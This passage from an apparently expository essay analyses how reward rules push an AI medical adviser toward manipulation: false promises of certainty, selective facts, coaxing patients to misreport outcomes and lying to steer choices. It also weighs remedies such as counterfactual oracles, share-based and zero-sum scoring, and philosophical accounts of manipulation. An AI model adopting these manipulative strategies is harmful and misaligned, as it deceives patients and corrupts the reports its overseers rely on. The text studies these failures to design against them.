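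The clinic could instead ask for separate forecasts of how likely the patient is to recover after surgery and after physiotherapy, and let the patient compare the answers, 80% and 50%. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that a question about a medical treatment elicits useful information only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Here the patients who choose at random provide that test. Erasing one answer in a hundred would lose at most 1.5 recoveries per thousand patients, a small loss in exchange for forecasts that the AI has no reason to distort.

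This works for two treatments whose result a machine can check. It can't train an adviser to explain a diagnosis well, suggest an option nobody had listed, or help someone keep up their exercises, because those things help only when someone reads them. The erasure must also be complete. If the patient asks a second oracle after the first answer disappears, as patients with several chatbots on their phones could easily do, the first oracle's best forecast describes a world in which someone reads the second oracle's answer.

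### A short list of permitted answers

The other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but restricts what it can contain. The oracle picks from a fixed list, perhaps only yes or no, and its reward covers that one answer and nothing later. A clinic could permit only "surgery" and "physiotherapy", so the oracle couldn't make a false promise or say that some stiffness is normal.

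However, the incentive remains, and the adviser can still act on it through its choice of answer. An oracle asked which stock will rise most may name one that rises because investors hear the name. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The clinic's question meets this condition for most patients. It causes a problem for a patient who would rather live with a stiff knee, because a reward for recovery favors the answer "surgery". The list of permitted answers stops the adviser from persuading her, but it also stops the adviser from giving caveats, including the odds that would help her refuse.

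Some recommendations are hard to score even after the results are in. For choosing research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's pick alongside a random one and rewarding the oracle for how much better its pick does. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. A one-word answer gives the oracle little room to persuade the judges, but judges who know which project it picked may still favor that project.

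### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) revives the hope of a powerful AI that has no goals in the world. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, and developers could use it as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

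Training on existing observations is ex-ante optimization. Readers can't change a record that already exists, so their actions can't improve the score of a model trained on it. A forecaster trained on the clinic's records from before anyone issued forecasts would learn to forecast 70% for keen patients and 30% for reluctant ones. This is an advantage over an outcome reward, and it doesn't depend on anyone detecting manipulation.

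It is harder to preserve once people use the system, because they will act on its answers and the next batch of observations will include the results. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that keep learning from new data converge to models that fit the world those models have produced. For the clinic, that means 75% and 25%, which does little harm. For the bank, it could mean high interest rates that cause defaults, which then appear to justify the rates.

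Selection is the more serious objection. Developers release several versions of a system and keep the ones that do best, and customers choose the product that seems to work. If the clinic tries three forecasters, each trained only on old records, and one happens to exaggerate (83% and 17%), that one will have the lowest error on live patients, so the clinic will keep it. The clinic's choice favors steering just as an outcome reward would, even though nobody gave the forecaster a goal or rewarded it for influencing anyone. To avoid this, a developer would have to compare versions only on old records or on hidden answers, and give up choosing the version whose users fare best.

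## What payment rules can and cannot make an adviser reveal

Hiding answers and training on old records both keep a forecaster honest by preventing people's reactions to a forecast from affecting its score. Economists and computer scientists have also studied whether the right payment can make honesty an adviser's best policy even when people read the advice and act on it. Their theorems assume an adviser that maximizes its expected pay. A trained language model only approximates such an adviser, but the theorems show which way a reward pushes it.

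### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happened. The logarithmic score pays ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Every score is therefore zero or negative, and the closer to zero the better. An adviser who believes that a treatment succeeds with probability *q*, and forecasts *p*, expects to earn

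*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The expected score is highest when *p* = *q*. If the adviser believes the probability is 70%, an honest forecast scores −0.61 on average, a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 and a forecast of 90% scores −0.76. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

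Properness in this sense assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what the forecaster is scored on. Suppose instead that a patient asks about two options and takes whichever has the higher forecast. Option X succeeds 60% of the time and option Y 5%. The clinic can score only the forecast for the option the patient takes, because nobody learns how the other would have turned out. Truthful forecasts earn these amounts on average:

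- X: 0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.40 ln 0.40 ≈ −0.67
- Y: 0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20

An adviser paid for accuracy does better when the patient takes Y, because Y's near-certain failure is easier to predict than X's outcome, which is close to a coin toss. The adviser can get the patient to choose Y just by claiming that X succeeds 4% of the time. It then receives −0.20 for an honest forecast of Y, and the lie about X goes untested because the patient doesn't take X.

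This problem doesn't arise in the original knee clinic, but only because the better treatment for each type of knee happens to be the more predictable one. If the clinic added a remedy that helped only one patient in twenty, the adviser would earn most by sending everyone to it.

Prediction markets pay forecasters for improving on the previous forecast, which leads to a different lie. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert instead reports the truth about solar but claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, the worse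 option, and the expert can expect a profit for correcting the solar forecast.

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) considers a decision maker who consults one adviser and always takes the option with the best forecast. It proves that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the adviser does best by being honest about the best option, as Hudson restates the result in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can reward accuracy without anyone having to specify which outcomes are good.

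### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues repair the incentive by testing every option some of the time. The decision maker reads the forecasts and then draws an option at random, usually the best one, but with at least a small chance of each of the others. The adviser's payment is

*s*(*p_a*, *o*) / *φ*(*a*),

where *a* is the option drawn, *φ*(*a*) its probability, *p_a* the forecast for it, *o* the outcome and *s* an ordinary strictly proper score. An option that comes up one time in a hundred counts a hundred times as much when it does. On average, the adviser earns the sum of its ordinary scores on all the options, whatever their probabilities, so it gains nothing by steering the choice. Honesty about X and Y earns −0.87 whichever of them the patient usually gets, and claiming that X succeeds 4% of the time lowers the total to −2.15.

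Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if each one might be marked and the rarely marked ones carry more weight. They also prove that strict honesty about every option requires the decision maker to choose at random, with some chance of choosing each option, apart from rare exceptions when there is a single adviser. An adviser has no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will try. The counterfactual oracle worked in the clinic only because patients who chose at random tried both treatments.

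This method deliberately gives some people the worse option. If one patient in a hundred gets Y instead of X, the clinic loses 5.5 successes per thousand patients. Making Y rarer reduces this loss but makes the payments more erratic. If Y has a 1% chance, an honest adviser loses about 300 points when a patient takes Y and unexpectedly recovers. At 0.1%, the adviser loses about 3,000. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and that training a model on very rare choices requires enormous amounts of data. Outside a clinical trial, few patients would accept even a small chance of getting a treatment that everyone expects to fail.

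### A share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the need for randomness by asking the adviser only to recommend an action and forecast its outcome. The decision maker follows the recommendation, observes what happens and pays according to a formula fixed in advance. The payment can't depend on what another action would have produced. They call the formula a proper decision scoring rule if the adviser can do no better than recommend the action that is best for the decision maker and forecast its outcome honestly.

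Such a rule can strictly reward honesty about the recommendation and about one feature of its outcome, the principal's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the value to her of each possible outcome. (If she has private evidence, the rule can also reward an honest forecast of that evidence.) Paying for forecasts of any other detail would draw the expert toward actions whose details are easy to predict. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to any of *m* outcomes with equal probability, and a worse one leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under the Brier score, another standard proper rule, an honest forecast earns 1 for the worse action and only 1/*m* for the best.

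This restriction could hurt a patient who wants to know the risks. Suppose a full recovery is worth 1, a stiff knee 0.5 and a serious complication 0, and surgery leads to these outcomes 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Surgery's expected utility is then 0.80. Reported probabilities of 62%, 36% and 2% also give 0.80, so under any proper rule an adviser that reports them can expect the same pay as an honest one. Yet it has understated the risk of a complication by a factor of five.

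When the principal has no private evidence, the proper rules have the form

payment = *n*(*r*) × *y* − *c*(*r*),

where *r* is the expected utility the adviser reports and *y* is the utility the principal actually gets. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret *n*(*r*) as a number of shares in the principal's project and *c*(*r*) as their price, apart from a constant. The number of shares can't be negative and can't fall as *r* rises. In one simple version, *n*(*r*) = *r* and the payment is

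*ry* − *r*²/2.

The payment rule works as if the adviser bought shares that each pay out *y*, at a price that starts at zero and rises with every purchase. The adviser stops buying when the next share costs more than it expects the share to pay, so the number it buys reveals what it thinks the project is worth. For option X, an honest report of 0.60 earns 0.18 on average, and an exaggerated report of 0.80 earns 0.16. Persuading the patient to take Y earns about 0.001 at best. The adviser now gains from recommending X, because it has a financial stake in the result.

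Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, none of them may "short-sell" the project, that is, hold a position that pays when it fails. The principal also generally cannot pay each expert according to how much their information changed her mind, as a prediction market does.

Shares avoid Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result because the rule isn't symmetric. The principal's preferences are part of the formula, so someone has to specify them.

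### When the adviser has other ways to affect the result

An ordinary outcome reward is the simplest share rule. An adviser that earns 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise holds one share in the recovery, and according to these theorems it has a good incentive to recommend the right treatment. But in the knee clinic, the same reward favors false promises and changed reports.

The theorems depend on an assumption that doesn't hold in the clinic. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the action and the evidence fix the probability of each outcome, and nothing else the expert says or does can change it. Chen and colleagues state that their experts can affect the future only by influencing the decision maker's action. This is nearly true for a consultant who recommends wind power, since the report doesn't change the weather. But a patient decides whether to follow the recommendation, and may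 also be the person who reports the result.

Suppose a type A patient has surgery and the clinic pays the adviser *ry* − *r*²/2, where *r* is the forecast probability of reported success and *y* is 1 if the patient reports success and 0 otherwise. An honest adviser forecasts 80% and earns 0.32 on average. If the adviser also persuades a third of disappointed patients to report a bad knee as a success, reported success rises to 86.7%. The adviser then earns the most by forecasting 86.7%, which pays 0.376 on average. The rule still elicits an accurate forecast of what patients will report, but the adviser has changed those reports.

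If a surgeon who never heard the advice examines every knee, that gain disappears. The gain from false certainty can remain, even when the success rate the patient hears is the one the rule scores. When the adviser honestly says 80%, 70% of type A patients follow the advice and the rest choose at random, so 75.5% recover. The adviser earns

0.80 × 0.755 − 0.32 = 0.284.

If it promises 100%, 95% of them follow the advice and 79.25% recover. The adviser earns

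1 × 0.7925 − 0.50 = 0.2925.

The rule penalizes the adviser for exaggerating, but the adviser gains more from the extra compliance than it loses to the penalty. This can't happen in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, because their principal always follows the recommendation, so the expert can't increase compliance by exaggerating.

Hudson points out that shares can also fail if outcomes change the decision maker's utility function or ability to report honestly. If a patient would rather live with a stiff knee than have surgery, an adviser with a share in her recovery still gains when she has the surgery. A share in her satisfaction would give the adviser a reason to change what satisfies her.

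### An adviser who prefers one decision

So far the adviser has cared only about its payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an adviser who also gains from the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

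Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40%, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster earns −0.611 on average by honestly reporting 30%, and −0.632 by reporting 40%. Lying lowers the average score by only about 0.022, so the forecaster profits from lying if a kickback is worth more than that.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule:

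payment = proper score − the adviser's own benefit from the decision taken.

Whenever the mayor rents the hall, she deducts the value of the kickback from the forecaster's payment. The payment and kickback together then equal an ordinary proper score, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form.

The deduction may lead the forecaster to refuse the job. If she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, she can say nothing and keep the kickback. To ensure that she accepts the job whatever she expects, the mayor may have to pay her as much as the most she could gain from the choice of venue. Boutilier therefore suggests consulting experts whose interests are small or already match the decision maker's. A developer training its own model doesn't need to make this payment, because the model can't turn down the work,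 but a clinic buying advice from a company may have to.

The mayor also has to know how much the kickback is worth. If she knows each of the forecaster's possible benefits to within a range of width *δ*, the forecaster can gain at most 2*δ* by lying. The forecaster is most tempted to lie near the threshold, where the harm is limited because the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall.

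A clinic could use the same method to cancel a commission that an adviser's developer earns on surgery. But deducting the commission would not stop the adviser from influencing how patients report their results. Boutilier's mayor does not have this problem, because the mayor can check the forecast against the weather, which neither the forecast nor the choice of venue affects.

### Competing advisers

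Hudson avoids having to specify anyone's preferences in the payment by making advisers compete. Two or more of them forecast the result of every option, and each one's payment is

its own score − the average score of the other advisers.

The scores come from the same symmetric, strictly proper rule and cover only the option the decision maker takes. An easily predicted option raises all the advisers' scores equally, so none of them gains by steering the decision toward it.

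Suppose two advisers assess X and Y, and the patient believes the more favorable forecast for each. If both are honest, each earns zero. If one claims that X has a 4% chance, the patient still sees the other's 60% and takes X, and the liar loses 1.27 to the honest adviser on average. If both understate X's chance, the patient takes Y and each earns zero, but either could earn 1.27 by telling the truth about X.

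Hudson proves that this holds generally. Whenever no adviser can gain by changing only its own forecasts (an equilibrium), the decision maker takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones, in which one adviser's gain is another's loss, can guarantee this.

Hudson trained models in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a process that accounted for how their forecasts changed the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The version that paired two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced it faster than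 training that only removed the incentive.

The main theorems assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. The experiments with differing forecasts are encouraging, but the environment was very simple.

Competition between advisers doesn't stop them from manipulating the patient's report either. Suppose two advisers both recommend surgery for type A patients. One honestly forecasts an 80% success rate. The other forecasts 86.7%, then persuades a third of disappointed patients to report success. This makes its forecast the more accurate one, so it gains about 0.015 per patient and its rival loses the same amount. Zero-sum scoring cancels the benefit of recommending an easily predicted option, because both advisers share that benefit, but an adviser can still gain by making the reported outcome fit its own forecast.

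### Separating the decision from the evaluation

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, July 2026), a theoretical preprint, focuses on this weakness. Della Penna argues that advice should be free to influence the decision but not the label, the record of the result that determines the adviser's pay. Once the decision is fixed, the label should come from something the adviser's report can't alter, such as a hidden test, an audit or other advisers' reports. Asking a language model to make the decision in one prompt and evaluate the advice in another isn't enough if the evaluator still sees the adviser's report.

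In practice some influence will leak through. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains the adviser's best policy, provided the other advisers are honest, whenever

*m* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

- *m* is the margin for honesty, the least expected pay that any lie would cost the adviser if nothing had contaminated the label.
- *D* is the most the adviser could gain outside the payment by changing the decision.
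- *L* is the label sensitivity, which can be set to the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment.
- *ε* is the leakage, the largest amount by which the probability of any result on the label can differ from what it would be under an uncontaminated evaluation of the same decision.

Leakage counts twice because it can lower an honest adviser's pay and raise a dishonest one's. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so *L* would be infinite. A developer would have to cap the score or use a bounded rule such as the Brier score.

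Suppose the clinic's payments range from 0 to 1, so *L* = 1. The most tempting lie would cost the adviser 0.20 under an uncontaminated evaluation, and a commission on surgery pays the adviser up to 0.05 for changing a decision. If the adviser can raise the share of patients reporting success by at most ten percentage points, the leakage is 0.10.

| Source of the label | *ε* | *D* + 2*Lε* | Is *m* = 0.20 large enough? |
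|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' reports | 0.10 | 0.25 | No |
| Patients' reports, with an independent surgeon's verdict used instead for a random 30% | 0.07 | 0.19 | Yes |
| A surgeon who has read the adviser's notes and is slightly swayed by them | 0.02 | 0.09 | Yes |

The clinic must choose the 30% unpredictably. If the adviser could tell which patients the surgeon would examine, it could be honest with them and manipulate the rest.

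Raising the pay doesn't fix the case in the first row. If the clinic multiplies every payment by ten, *m* rises to 2 and *L* to 10, and the condition becomes 2 > 0.05 + 2, which is still false. Larger payments can outweigh an outside commission, but they increase the gain from influencing the label in the same proportion. The condition is sufficient for honesty but not necessary, so an adviser may stay honest even when it fails. But Della Penna constructs a case in which leakage is as harmful as the formula allows, so a smaller allowance for leakage would not be safe in general.

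The condition protects a margin for honesty, but some other payment rule has to create that margin. In the clinic, the share rule pays 0.2925 for promising certainty and 0.284 for honesty, so the margin *m* is negative even when an independent surgeon examines every knee. The false promise works by changing the patient's decision, which Della Penna's separation deliberately does not prevent.

Della Penna proposes experiments but reports none. One would gradually reveal an adviser's report to its evaluator and check whether the margin for honesty shrinks no faster than the formula allows. Tests can detect leakage but, when labels are complex, can't show that it stays below a given level. Della Penna suggests guaranteeing a limit with techniques such as differential privacy, which adds enough noise to an evaluation that no single report can change it much. This could work for an automated evaluator,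 but a patient who has spent an hour talking to the adviser can't evaluate the result as if the conversation had never happened. The theory also doesn't solve collusion between advisers or establish whether language models will find the most profitable strategy. Hudson's small models learned to manipulate the decision when their training rewarded it directly, but nobody has measured *m*, *D* and *ε* for a deployed AI adviser.

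## What makes influence manipulative

None of the reward rules reliably stops the clinic's adviser from making false promises, and it isn't obvious that a developer should want to stop it. The promises lead patients to the treatment that suits them, and more of them recover. Anyone who objects has to explain what is wrong with influencing patients this way. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes influence manipulative, and these conflict on cases like this one.

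Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) separates the question of which kinds of influence count as manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The distinction matters here because an adviser might manipulate a patient and still do her good.

Suppose a type A patient has no firm view about her treatment. Surgery would give her an 80% chance of success and physiotherapy 50%. The adviser recommends surgery in one of four ways:

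- Plain advice: it gives her both success rates and the main risks, and explains why surgery looks better.
- Selective facts: it tells her, truthfully, that surgery works for four in five knees like hers, and describes a patient who was hiking again within a year. It leaves out that half of such patients recover with physiotherapy.
- False certainty: it promises that surgery will fix her knee.
- Encouragement: it gives the plain advice, then tells her that she has coped well with a hard year and will cope with this too. Training kept that sentence because patients who hear it follow the advice more often.

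In each case she has the surgery, and her chance of recovery is 80% instead of the 65% she would have had by choosing at random.

### Getting around a person's reason

People can be manipulated even when they reason about their choice. The patient hears every word of the false promise, thinks about it and decides, and so do people who are guilt-tripped or nagged. A subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without considering whether they wanted it would clearly be manipulation that bypasses reason, but very little manipulation works that way.

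A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, which is too broad. A graphic picture of what smoking does may tell smokers nothing new, and dressing up for an interview gives the employer little evidence of what the applicant is like on other days. Both would count as manipulation under this definition, though few people would call them manipulative. The clinic's encouragement and a nurse's kind tone of voice would count too. We could excuse the nurse by treating fitting emotions as part of reason, but then we would have to say which appeals to emotion are fitting, which is close to the original question.

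Massimo Renzo, whose 2025 work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that a manipulator needs the victim to reason, rather than bypassing her reasoning. The manipulator intentionally interferes so that she responds badly to her reasons. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The false promise fits this account well, because the patient has a good reason to choose surgery (80% is better than 50%) but chooses it because she thinks it can't fail.

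Renzo's definition is hard to apply when we don't know which reasons a person should respond to. For example, a patient who would rather live with a stiff knee than have an operation has a medical reason for surgery and a personal reason against it. If her adviser plays down the personal reason, whether this is manipulation under the definition depends on which reason she should respond to.

### Trickery and pressure

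In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. On this view, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. Noggle also argued that manipulation can't simply be deception, because some forms of it seem to involve none.

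The false promise fails the test. The selective facts also fail, though each is true, because they draw the patient's attention away from physiotherapy. The encouragement passes if it leaves her about as confident as she should be.

Defenders of this approach disagree about whose standards apply. Noggle's early version used the influencer's own, so a person who sincerely passes on a mistake isn't manipulating anyone. Others, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the mental state is in fact faulty. This choice matters for an AI adviser. If training has left a model with an inflated estimate of surgery's success, the patient ends up with the same false belief whether or not the model "believes" the estimate. It is also much easier to check the estimate against hospital records than to find out what the model believes.

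Nagging and emotional blackmail are hard to explain if manipulation is defined as trickery, because the victim may understand exactly what is happening. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. They classed this pressure as manipulation rather than coercion, because the patient could still refuse. None of the clinic's four messages exerts such pressure as written. The encouragement would start to if a patient felt that refusing surgery would let the adviser down, which is a real possibility for people who want an app to be proud of them.

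Manipulation can't be defined as pressure alone, as most proponents of the pressure view accept, because many tricksters never use pressure. We could define it as either trickery or pressure, but that doesn't explain why one word covers both. Noggle's explanation, which he calls the Mistake Account in his 2025 book *Manipulation*, is that manipulation works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure produces a faulty choice, in which people act against their own better judgment because a lesser good, such as an end to nagging, is available right away.

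Noggle's account is neat, but it may not cover every case of pressure. A parent who buys a phone after a month of a teenager's nagging may have sensibly judged that peace was worth the cost of the phone. If so, either the teenager manipulated the parent without causing a mistake, or the nagging wasn't manipulation. Both conclusions are awkward for Noggle.

### Hidden influence

Writers on digital technology often prefer a different definition. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The definition explains why people worry about systems that know a great deal about their users, even when the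 products are harmless. On this view, the deeper injury is to people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives.

The patient can't see what the selective facts leave out or that the promise is false, so both count as manipulation. The encouragement probably does too if it works on a weakness, such as loneliness. She hears the warmth but doesn't know why the adviser offers it. She doesn't know why it gives her plain odds either, but those don't exploit a weakness.

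Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is often done openly. He borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which someone competing for a promotion keeps drinking in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, and doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse. In Klenk's own case, an online marketer who knows exactly how targeted advertising works sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognizes the tactic but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

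He also thinks the definition puts responsibility in the wrong place. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the salesman no longer counts as manipulating him, although the salesman has done nothing differently. Defenders could reply that attempting hidden influence is enough, but Susser and co-authors, as Klenk reads them, require the influence to stay hidden. Under that definition, a notice in the clinic explaining that the adviser's warmth is there to raise compliance would end the manipulation, even if the warmth still raised compliance just as much.

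### Wording and deliberation

In a 2016 definition that Klenk quotes, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an action manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, which suits Sunstein's interest in nudges, subtle changes in how a choice is presented that push people toward a better option. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon who knows this and always talks about survival changes her patients' decisions without giving them anything new to think about.

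The surgeon's defenders point out that she has to say one or the other first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a counterexample, in which a passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. An AI adviser faces the surgeon's choice in every sentence, and rewarding it for outcomes favors whichever wording produces the rewarded result.

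Harmless influence that doesn't engage deliberation, such as a shout of "duck!", is a problem for Sunstein's definition. Klenk adds that the word "sufficiently" relies on an unstated theory of how much deliberation people are owed. In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein doubts that any precise definition will capture the everyday idea. He still argues for a legal right against manipulation, with applications to AI and deepfakes, because a right needs only an approximate definition that picks out the cases worth regulating. That is reasonable for a legislator, but a developer who has to score millions of mild cases needs a more precise definition.

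### Where the verdicts part

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do so. Klenk later renamed this carelessness "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are very careful.

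The table applies each account to the four messages, treating the adviser as if it acted intentionally, which is itself in dispute.

| Manipulation as | Plain advice | Selective facts | False certainty | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason altogether | No | No | No | No |
| Interfering with her response to reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it drowns out her doubts |
| Inducing a faulty mental state | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it makes her overconfident |
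| Pressure | No | No | No | Only if refusing now feels costly |
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Failing to engage her deliberation | No | Probably | Yes | Probably not, since she also has the odds |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes, if the adviser uses it only because it works | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The false promise is manipulative on most accounts, and the accounts that exclude it are too narrow to cover manipulation in general. Accounts differ much more on the encouragement. Shlomo Cohen suspects that no definition will ever settle such cases. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), he finds that rational persuasion, deception and coercion don't adequately explain manipulation, either alone or in any existing combination, and he treats it as a cluster of features that come in degrees. The philosopher Anne Barnhill offers more practical advice: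 name the feature that prompted the accusation, then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. For the encouragement, a clinic could check whether it makes patients overconfident or reluctant to refuse.

### Good reasons that the adviser gives because they work

The plain advice counts as manipulative only under the indifference account, and this disagreement between the accounts becomes pressing when an AI is rewarded for outcomes. Suppose the clinic's patients distrust bold promises, so that only 60% follow a false promise while 70% follow plain advice. Training then favors the plain advice, because it earns 0.705 and the promise earns 0.69. The patient hears exactly what a conscientious doctor would tell her. But in the original clinic, where 95% of patients follow the promise, the same reward favors the promise.

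Klenk's account implies that the adviser is acting manipulatively even when it gives her the true odds, because its training selected that answer for its effect on recoveries and would have selected a different answer if that had a bigger effect. He summarizes the manipulator's attitude as "I would have chosen m even if it did not reveal your reasons", where *m* is the method of influence.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) disputes what Gorin describes as the dominant view, that manipulators always bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. He argued that people can manipulate with nothing but good reasons. He later described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which it can do without damaging anyone's ability to think. Claudia Mills similarly wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so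 either a good or a bad reason will do if it moves the person.

The case for this view is that the patient can't check the odds herself, so she depends on the adviser to tell her if they are bad. The patient who would rather live with a stiff knee chooses physiotherapy when she hears the plain odds. That earns the adviser less, so the adviser has an incentive to tell her something else. The same adviser told the first patient the truth because it happened to lead her to the choice that earned more.

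The reply is that this doesn't change what the adviser did to her. She knows the odds and the risks, she has compared the treatments fairly, and nobody pressed her. On Noggle's account, there is no mistake. In a 2026 book described in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), Thomas Douglas defends a right against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes insensitive to the relevant reasons. If the process that changed her mind begins when she hears the odds, it is sensitive to those reasons, because different odds would have led her to think differently. It is less clear whether the process is sensitive enough to them if it includes the training that selected the words, because that training was sensitive to compliance.

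Under an account based on the influencer's attitude, people who seem to have wronged nobody can also count as manipulative. For example, a surgeon might want her patients to agree to operations and explain the risks only because the hospital's lawyers insist. She would say something else if the lawyers let her. On Klenk's account, she acts manipulatively toward these patients even though she informs them properly.

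Klenk accepts that his account is broad. It covers much ordinary selling, and parents who get small children to do things without explaining why. He doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, and suspects that parents are often justified. This is consistent, but it makes his verdict on the plain advice less alarming than it sounds, because a developer who learns that the adviser is "manipulative" in this sense still doesn't know whether it has wronged anyone.

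Klenk also distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated and defines only the first, which removes much of the conflict. An adviser can act manipulatively toward a patient without manipulating them, just as a driver can be reckless without hurting anyone. The content of the advice matters most when we judge a single conversation, but to judge a training method we need to know what the adviser will say once good reasons stop working, and we can't learn that from transcripts of honest advice.

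Judging influence by its content isn't straightforward either. *How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, points out that an AI can manipulate people while telling them the whole truth, just by choosing the order of the facts. The post suggests that explanation and manipulation may differ only in whether people end up understanding their situation better. But it also counts rewarding an AI for people's understanding as rewarding manipulation, because the AI then has a reason to aim for particular mental states. That conclusion doesn't follow on Klenk's account, because an adviser that chooses its words for the reasons they reveal isn't manipulative, even if it wants to change someone's mind. The practical obstacle is measuring understanding, which the post calls "very subtle".

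### Intent

A trained model may not want or care about anything, though people naturally describe an adviser as wanting compliance or not caring about reasons. Carroll and colleagues organize the problem of AI manipulation around four questions: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Causal diagrams can help answer the first question, but the other three are harder.

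Under one definition, a behavior is intended if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. Calling a behavior intended in this sense doesn't imply that the system is conscious, and it doesn't excuse the designers. Including intent in a definition of manipulation means that someone has to measure it, and researchers disagree about how. Without that requirement, the definition would cover a system that produced a manipulative sentence once, while trying out random variations during training.

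Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner have a causal definition, which Carroll and colleagues report in outline. An action is intended if

1. the agent performed it,
2. the agent could have done something else, and
3. no alternative had a higher expected utility, according to the agent's own model of the world and its own utility function.

Suppose the clinic's adviser can stay silent, which earns 0.60, give honest advice with caveats, which earns 0.705, or make the false promise, which earns 0.7425. If the adviser's own model and utilities match those figures, it intends the promise. That condition is hard to check because nobody can simply read a utility function out of a language model.

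Under Henry Ashton's definition, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result only if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The adviser could therefore intend a patient's false confidence only if it could detect that confidence, perhaps from her replies. An adviser that sends one message and later receives a recovery score might intend her recovery without intending the false belief that led to it.

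Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. This definition suggests an experiment that doesn't require looking inside the model. A developer could retrain the adviser on simulated patients who distrust promises. If the adviser stops making promises, it had been making them for their effect on compliance. The experiment would also test for Klenk's indifference, since it would show whether the adviser still gives honest advice when something else works better.

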